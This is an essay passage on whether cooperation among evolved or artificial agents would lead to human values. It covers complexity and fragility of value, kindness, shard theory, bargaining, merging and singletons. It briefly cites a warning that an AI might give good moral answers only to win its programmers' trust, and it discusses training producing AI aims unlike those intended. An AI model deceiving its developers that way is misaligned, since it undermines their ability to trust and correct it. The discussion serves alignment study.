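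How much convergence we find also depends on how closely we look. In the comments on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the transcript of Millidge's talk, one reader imagines tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another answers that each drive on Millidge's list is useful to any creature that lives with others, though it could evolve in somewhat different forms. The two readers may not disagree much. Crabs and mice both have legs because both have to walk, even though their legs are built differently.

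A further comment describes affection as a range. At one end, a creature associates a companion with something good, such as food. At the other, it seeks out a friend's company, feels better for it and tries to help the friend do well in life. Cooperation makes the first kind likely in any species that can recognise its partners, but most people would miss the second kind if it were absent.

### Could a short rule have produced all this?

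*Complexity of value* gives a general reason to doubt that any simple principle covers everything people want. Suppose a full description of human values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 zeros and ones. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length but only 2⁷⁹²⁰ that are ten bytes shorter, so only about one in 2⁸⁰, or one in a million billion billion, could be shortened by even ten bytes.

This would be close to decisive if human values were a random string. But they have causes, and a simple cause can produce a simple pattern. A row of 1,000 alternating digits is also one string among a vast number, but we can describe it in five words because a simple rule produced it. A defender of the cooperation claim could say that selection for cooperation is the simple rule that produced our values.

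Yudkowsky allows that a fairly short program might pick out human values by re-running evolution, but the program he imagines creates a hundred billion intelligent species and discards them until it finds one that resembles humanity. He made the number up, so it isn't evidence. But the example illustrates why a defender of convergence has to show that a simple process would usually lead to human values, not just that it did so once.

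### Sympathy, boredom and consciousness

Yudkowsky has also tried to say which parts of human value matter most, though he calls this "a fool's errand". In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, and that if aliens had evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with them.

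In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky estimated how likely other minds are to have something like three human traits. Cooperation is a plausible source of only one of them. Boredom probably comes from the need to explore, which a castaway has too, and it is unclear whether cooperation has anything to do with consciousness.

| | An alien species that evolved | A machine that wants only paperclips |
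|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom like ours | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

These are guesses, and another commenter complained that he hadn't supported them. He gave brief reasons for the first two rows, based on how brains learn and get used to things. If he is right about those rows, evolved minds may have more in common with us than his essay suggests, for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

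The short list is also in some tension with the thesis. If we could be friends with aliens who shared three of our qualities, a good future doesn't require every detail of human taste. Yudkowsky could reply that each of the three qualities is complicated, but he accepts that the aliens' boredom need only be similar enough to ours for each species to find the other's civilisation worth visiting.

### Does losing one part ruin the rest?

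*Value is Fragile* describes several minds that have nearly all of what humans value. One doesn't mind repetition, so it replays its best experience forever. Another wants the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of it happens. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third is possible, and he doesn't claim that losing any single part of human value would make the future worthless.

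Whether he is right about the fatal ones depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a civilisation has 10 units of resources to divide between making discoveries and supporting conscious beings who can enjoy them. If discoveries are worth something only when somebody enjoys them, we can calculate the total value by multiplying the two amounts. An even split gives 5 × 5, or 25. A civilisation that cares only about discoveries spends everything on them and gets 10 × 0, or 0.

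Other parts probably add to the total instead of multiplying it. A future with love, discovery and music but no jokes would be poorer, though few of us would call it worthless. Consciousness is the best candidate for a part that multiplies, since perhaps nothing can be good for a being that experiences nothing. Novelty is harder to place. A man who replayed one blissful afternoon for ever would miss a great deal, but his life might still be worth something.

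The damage also depends on how much power the civilisation that cares only about discoveries has. If it could move just 1 unit away from the even split, it would still get 6 × 4, or 24. Two sets of aims can agree closely about ordinary choices but lead to very different ones when somebody pursues one set without limit. AI researchers call this "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

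Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objected in 2019 that forgetting a whole part is an unusual mistake. She compared it to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. Someone making a list might do that, but a program that learns from thousands of photographs is more likely to draw a face that is slightly off. In the example, a civilisation that spends 9 units on discoveries and 1 on conscious beings gets 9 × 1 = 9, which is about a third of the best result and much better than nothing.

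Grace's objection is good when a mind has learned its values from humans, but it is weaker for cooperators that developed without us. Nothing in FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will, gives any weight to music, so the difference from human values is more than a slight error.

### Simple futures and complicated ones

Even a ruler with every human value might create a simple world. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that most human wants are easy to satisfy for anyone with the resources of a galaxy. Suppose the ruler has 20 wants. Nineteen need 1 unit of resources each to be fully satisfied, and the last can use any amount. With 20 units, the last want gets 5 percent of the resources. With a million, it gets more than 99.99 percent, so almost everything in the world serves that want. If the values of satisfying each want add up, a machine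 with only the last want would do nearly as well by the ruler's standards as a machine with all 20. If they multiply, the other 19 are still essential.

Simple aims can also have complicated results. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and it has produced rainforests. One critic of Yudkowsky doubted that a future controlled by a paperclip-making machine would be dull, since the machine would have to master space travel and take planets apart. But people don't value complexity for its own sake. Tax codes are complicated, for example, and few people enjoy reading them. So even if selection for cooperation led to a complex society of machines, we would still need to know whether anyone in it enjoyed anything.

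### Is even kindness an accident?

Soares argued in 2022 that kindness is "unnatural", even though it looks like the value that cooperation is surest to produce. Kindness may have helped our ancestors form alliances, but he thinks other traits could have done the same job. That kindness evolved instead depended on details of the human brain. For example, people may understand others partly with the same circuits they use to understand themselves, which could make somebody else's pain a little like their own. A mind that predicted others without using such shared circuits would lack this reason to care about them. Soares also thinks that a mind able to examine its own motives might find other ways to get the benefits of kindness and stop being kind.

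One commenter replied that kindness is common enough in nature that "contingent" would be a better word. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has explained how cooperation can become common. Young animals often settle near their parents, so cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. Suppose a creature meets its own type in a share *r* of its encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. If *r* is more than one half, cooperators outscore defectors with Axelrod's points, however common they are. But this process would favour cooperation among microbes as readily as among mammals, so it explains helpful behaviour better than caring.

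Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in 2023 that complicated minds are more likely to contain a little kindness. He meant very small amounts, such as using a millionth of one's resources to let weaker creatures have what they want. He thinks humans already do more than that, and that there is little selection pressure against kindness that takes so few resources. Suppose each of a mind's motives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. A mind with ten motives has a 1 percent chance of containing a kind one, and a mind with 5,000 has a chance of over 99 percent. If the 5,000 motives had equal shares of the mind's resources, a single kind one would control 0.02 percent, which could be plenty for a small species that only wanted to keep one planet.

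The same argument applies to cruelty. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a mind with 5,000 motives may well have a wish to see its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that other minds might care about us in ways we would hate, and denied only that they would probably be completely indifferent.

Christiano and Soares also disagree about what follows if human kindness had many accidental causes. Yudkowsky had listed about ten influences, including the need to trade favours and brains too limited to keep exact accounts of them. Soares and Yudkowsky think so many contingencies make kindness seem unlikely to arise again. Christiano thinks each influence probably added a little by itself, and that other species would have their own. Suppose there are ten influences, each independently present in half of all cooperating species. If kindness requires all ten, about one species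 in a thousand has it, but if any five are enough, 62 percent do. We can't tell which is closer to the truth by studying only humans, because a kind species would look the same in either case.

Soares also replied that wanting the weak to get what they want is a narrower motive than it sounds, and he doubts that humans have it. He thinks people who met a young alien species would rather teach it about friendship than grant its wishes. Christiano thinks ordinary people would ask the aliens about the plan and try something else if they hated it. Each description fits some people. One commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but didn't think chickens would improve a perfect world.

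Christiano found one argument against his view persuasive. Evolution made humans kind before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, while developers keep training AI systems after the systems have become clever. If kindness lowers a system's performance enough during that training, it will probably disappear.

Bargaining has almost no role in this dispute. Soares thinks kindness happened to solve a problem of cooperation. Christiano's argument is about creatures too weak to offer anything in return, and it would apply equally to a mind that had never had anyone to cooperate with.

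### Simple drives and a lot of learning

Complex adult values may grow from simple beginnings. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, genes don't specify most of what a person values. They supply a brain that learns and some crude rewards, such as those for sweetness or company. When something brings a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Over the years a person acquires many separate motives, or "shards", and different situations activate different ones.

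People learn words in a similar way. An adult may know 20,000 words without having a gene for any of them. If values are like this, step 1 of the argument needs correcting, because the parts share a few sources and so are not fully independent. A mind with the right drives might then acquire many human values without anybody listing them.

It would also need the right upbringing. Children with the same kind of brain learn different languages depending on where they grow up. Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human social feeling, suspects that some of these drives may work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. Agents with other rewards, or with no childhood, could learn to cooperate perfectly well and still care about quite different things. Shard theory therefore makes human values look easier to produce than Yudkowsky feared, but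 it doesn't give cooperation any special role in producing them.

### Learning values from human writing

Language models have learned a great deal about what people value from what people have written. *Complexity of value*, a page Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, warned that examples might leave out distinctions that matter, and that an AI that gave good moral answers would more likely be saying whatever made its programmers trust it. Today's chatbots usually give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. This is some evidence that a machine can learn what people value even if nobody can write it down.

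An AI can know what people value without wanting it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI aims only loosely related to those its developers intended, much as natural selection for finding energy gave people a taste for sweetness that a calorie-free sweetener can satisfy. Their critics expect an AI's aims to be closer to the intended ones because developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to reward and correct mistakes.

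If the critics are right and a language model does come to care about string quartets, it does so because people loved them and wrote about them. This wouldn't show that AIs tend to develop such values without learning them from humans. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky concluded that a wise strategy would rely on this kind of detailed learning from human values. A model that succeeded at it would show that he was too pessimistic about how hard it is, but the values it learned would still be complex.

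A defender of the cooperation claim could answer that companies also reward chatbots for being helpful, which looks like selection for cooperation. Christiano makes a related point, that training rewards being kind to humans. But those rewards depend on the human tastes of the people who judge the answers, and the same process would produce rude chatbots if the judges preferred them.

A fairer test would use agents that learned to cooperate with one another without any exposure to human writing. The pricing programs meet this description but were extremely simple, so their lack of other interests is weak evidence about what more capable agents would develop.

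### Would fragility set humans against one another?

If a small difference in values can ruin the future, differences between people ought to be dangerous too. Carlsmith explores this in "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024). His "atheism" is a refusal to trust that nature or intelligence will bring about good things by itself, and he asks whether this distrust should extend to other people.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future that repeated one perfect experience forever, or one that people spent in a pleasant simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would be destroying nearly everything of value. People who agree about almost every practical question can also want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want more pleasure and less suffering, would give to the same famine appeal as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical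 utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life.

Carlsmith follows the reasoning to the absurd conclusion that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even the person they will be after reading a book or falling in love. He doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip machine. He also warns against judging others, or AI systems, by asking what they would do with the whole universe if nothing could stop them.

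His essay leaves defenders of step 4 with two options. They can say that small differences in values are disastrous, which implies that most humans are a danger to one another, or they can say that human differences are tolerable and find some further reason to fear the values of other cooperators. The best reason is that humans mostly disagree about how much weight to give things they all care about, whereas other minds might not value some of those things at all. This works well for consciousness but less well for boredom, because Carlsmith's friends are human and seem not to mind repetition. Either they would change their minds if they thought about it longer, or novelty is less essential than Yudkowsky believes.

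People's values might converge if they reflected for longer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to pursue it. If so, even a global dictatorship might have a good chance of turning out well. Carlsmith regards strong convergence as a convenient hypothesis that still needs defending. Someone can reason consistently to a strange ideal without ever facing a failure like the bridge collapse that eventually shows an engineer his beliefs about steel are false.

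In his July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith returned to the subject and asked whether good values might have built-in disadvantages against other values. Millidge's view is closer to Carlsmith's than one might expect. When a commenter on Millidge's own talk wrote that no natural force systematically produces goodness, Millidge replied that he mostly agreed, but thought agents might end up cooperating from many different starting points.

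## Could cooperation protect values that it does not produce?

People can protect a value without sharing it. In a town where most people find opera dull, an opera house can stay open if its audience buys enough tickets and nobody else minds. The need to cooperate didn't give anyone a taste for opera, but peaceful neighbours and reliable contracts help those who have one. Much of what humans value might survive among other cooperators in the same way, even if those cooperators would never have come to value it.

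### Toleration and trade

The simplest arrangement is toleration, in which each party leaves the others alone within some area, such as a home or a church, and expects the same in return. A Catholic and a Protestant may each wish the other's church didn't exist but still prefer freedom of worship to a fight that either could lose. Neither has to know what goes on in the other's church, so the rule can also protect practices nobody had thought of when they agreed to it.

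Trade can achieve more, because each side can give up what it cares about least. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle for the future between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of complete victory, which is worth 100 points to it, and defeat is worth nothing, so each can expect 50 points on average. The ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, beginning with insects, and keep some of each species. Tomasik guesses that this compromise might be worth 60 points to each side.

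The deal works because both sides can satisfy their most important wishes first. An agent whose satisfaction grew with the square of its resources would refuse it, because half of everything would give it only a quarter of its maximum satisfaction, while tossing a coin for everything would give it half on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He also points out that people offered money for something they hold sacred often become less willing to give it up, though they may exchange it for something else sacred.

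Partners gain most when the same resources can serve both. In an example from Forethought, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could together build a society of blissful, wise people. Similar values can be harder to reconcile. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Cooperation may therefore protect a value better when partners want quite different things than when they want nearly the same thing.

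### What 1 percent buys

Partners could also merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considers two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to make sure the staff serve the new company and not themselves. Dai suggests that merging might suit AI systems better than it suits companies, because two AI systems could build a third to pursue both sets of goals.

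Millidge compares each party's weight in the merged goals to equity, an owner's share in a company. One commenter on his talk describes a large mind that cares about paperclips merging with a newcomer that cares about staples and has 1 percent of the bargaining power. The merged mind cares 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples, and the commenter thinks the merger can leave both better off.

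Whether the newcomer is better off depends on what it wants, because 1 percent of the weight is not the same as 1 percent of the resources. Let each party's satisfaction run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each gets equal satisfaction from every kilogram of metal used for its purpose. If the merged mind uses a share *s* of the metal for staples, it achieves

0.99(1 − *s*) + 0.01*s*.

Moving a kilogram from paperclips to staples always lowers this total, so the merged mind makes no staples. The newcomer should refuse to merge unless the contract guarantees it some of the metal.

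A newcomer with a more modest wish does much better. If it wants only one island where people play string quartets, and the island takes 0.1 percent of all resources, keeping the island lowers the paperclip part of the total by about 0.001 and raises the other part by 0.01, so the merged mind keeps it. The merged mind would satisfy any wish that took less than about 1 percent of the resources to satisfy completely.

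A wish for no suffering anywhere can't be satisfied on an island. Suppose the large mind runs programs that suffer, and painless programs would do the same work but use more resources. The table compares the newcomer's prospects under the two kinds of contract.

| What the newcomer wants | Resources needed | With 1% of the weight | With 1% of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One island for music | 0.1% | Gets the island | Gets the island and has 0.9% to spare |
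| As many staples as possible | No limit | Gets none | Gets 1% of the possible staples |
| No suffering, if painless programs are cheap | 0.5% | All the suffering ends | Can pay to end all of it |
| No suffering, if they are expensive | 3% | None of it ends | Can pay to end a third of it |

Tomasik compares such suffering to pollution, which people can pay others to reduce if it bothers them. A newcomer who wanted less suffering would be glad to end a third of it, but one who thought that any suffering spoiled the world would have spent everything and gained nothing, because the rest would remain.

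Caring about what happens everywhere also makes a party easier to threaten. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand his money by threatening to mistreat them. Whether he pays or not, he may wish she had never existed. If Bob only wants his island and can defend it, Alice has much less to threaten.

A weight of 1 percent may not stay fixed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that when the parties disagree about facts, fixed weights generally leave possible gains unused. Each side would accept a deal in which its weight grows when its predictions turn out better than the other's. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares this to settling a bet. Suppose the newcomer gives some event a 90 percent chance and the large mind gives it 10 percent. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.01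 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the newcomer and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the large mind, so the newcomer's weight rises to about 8 percent. If it doesn't happen, the newcomer's weight falls to about 0.11 percent, just enough to keep the island. Although everyone would still value string quartets as much as before, the musicians would lose the island after one more mistake like that.

### Somebody has to ask for it

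These arrangements protect a value only if somebody with bargaining power holds it. The dying orphan and the thirsty ponies have no bargaining power, but a nurse or a farmer who cares about them may have some. Forethought similarly expects that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could secure a good deal for them if the deal took little from everyone else.

Such a minority is more likely to have some power when many people share it. If one person in a hundred holds a value, and ten people chosen at random control everything, there is about a 10 percent chance that any of them holds it. With a thousand people in control, the chance is over 99.99 percent. Even then, Forethought warns that under majority rule the majority could ban something that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly, and the minority couldn't legally buy it.

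### Can goodness compete?

The holders of a value also have to keep their bargaining power. In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith supposes that AI systems faithfully do what their owners want. He expects human workers to become uncompetitive, but thinks human values could stay competitive. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children even if the children aren't good at fighting.

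Competition can leave every competitor worse off, as when two countries build huge arsenals though both would prefer small ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help rivals agree to stop such races. He worries more about cases where what Paul Christiano called strategy-stealing fails. In strategy-stealing, someone who wants a happy world gathers resources exactly as someone who wants only paperclips would, then uses them differently at the end. If this always worked, having good values would not put anyone at a competitive disadvantage.

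Carlsmith's main example of a failure is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, which even an agent that wants only to make paperclips would consider a waste. If each galaxy belongs to whoever arrives first, a 1 percent advantage in speed may win all of them. Other agents can't offer the locust a slower race that it would prefer, because it wants to consume resources quickly.

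Good values could also be a handicap in more ordinary ways. Their holders may refuse to lie, steal, or cause suffering, even when that would be the most effective strategy. They may have fragile human bodies to defend. They may spend resources on ensuring that their successors share their values, or stop to think while others rush ahead. Some values may also be harder to persuade people to adopt. Love of a particular person is a vulnerability, since a kidnapper could extort a great deal from Amina by taking her son.

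One listener objected that such disadvantages can fall on bad values too, since a cruel ruler may also have principles or children. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible values. The physics of war in space may also favour defenders. A commenter on the talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 percent and guessed that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident about how such wars would go.

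He thinks a world of locusts might not be empty. The locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, so they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself. He is more doubtful that they would have beauty, since missiles work very well and are "not actually that beautiful", or love, since agents that are kind to useful partners may not be kind to the weak.

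### Changing what pays

In the 2004 paper where he imagined an uninhabited society, Bostrom also proposed a remedy, which was to change what is profitable, for instance by taxing work done by joyless programs and subsidising minds that enjoy themselves. He rejected preventing joyless competitors from arising, because some people today would happily give up their leisure to get ahead, and making sure that nobody ever became like them might require a society in which nothing could change.

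A small tax could be enough to protect values that cooperation does not produce. In the earlier example, two populations are equally rich. One grows 3 percent a year and feels nothing, and the other grows 2 percent and enjoys life. If the first gives the second about half a percent of its wealth each year, they stay equally rich forever, and their combined wealth grows 2.5 percent a year.

But a neighbouring country without the tax, where everybody is joyless, would grow 3 percent a year. If the two countries started equally rich, the neighbour would be about 11 times richer after 500 years, and could perhaps take whatever it wanted. For this reason Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance, a dictatorship or a very powerful machine. *What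 is a Singleton?* adds the case where all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. If cooperation did lead everyone to human values, it would protect those values by itself.

Bostrom doubted that markets could protect these values. Beings who do not enjoy their lives might rob those who do, and values might change from one generation to the next. If a million people wanted happy minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay for them. He saw some hope in bargaining, even during a war. Beings who enjoy their lives could join the side that turned out to win, and they would be safe afterwards if its members could permanently bind themselves to their agreement. But he thought it would be less wasteful to reach such an agreement without the war.

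Whoever can protect values everywhere can also suppress them everywhere. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might become a global and permanent oppressive regime. He also thought that it could leave people largely alone and step in only when something threatened its constitution, though its subjects would have to trust it to stop there. Carlsmith also finds strong central control frightening and warns that people who ask for it tend to imagine the perfect version and may get tyranny or stagnation instead. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts.

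### If competition never stops

Perhaps no arrangement could permanently separate values from competition. An agent that insists that its successors share its exact values has to check each one, while a less strict agent can multiply and experiment faster. Departments and factions would still compete inside a world government. Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for a similar problem, in which some members of a merged mind start reproducing for their own benefit.

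Even a small risk of losing a value would add up over generations. If each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping a value, and nobody rediscovers it, the value has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 generations and a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Better checking would improve these odds, but an agent that put too many resources into checking would fall behind others.

Endless competition would not necessarily harm human values more than others. It would also wear down a paperclip maker that insisted on exact copies of itself. Competition also doesn't eliminate everything that isn't useful, since most land vertebrates still have a version of the five-fingered limb their ancestors had over 300 million years ago. Forethought notes that altruists may even have an advantage, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save, and savings grow. However,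 fanatics who are equally patient can save just as much.

More hopefully, toleration itself may help societies compete, as Millidge thinks it helped liberal ones. When Louis XIV stopped tolerating France's Protestants in 1685, many skilled weavers and clockmakers left for England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic, so his rivals gained by tolerating them. If this happens often, protecting other people's values needn't be a sacrifice.

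Liberal societies also had coal, navies and colonies, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from toleration. Carlsmith adds that a century or so is a small sample for judging every possible political system. The advantage of toleration may also depend on what the tolerated people can do for the state. Losing the weavers hurt France because it needed cloth, but a state whose machines did all the weaving could have expelled them without running short of cloth.
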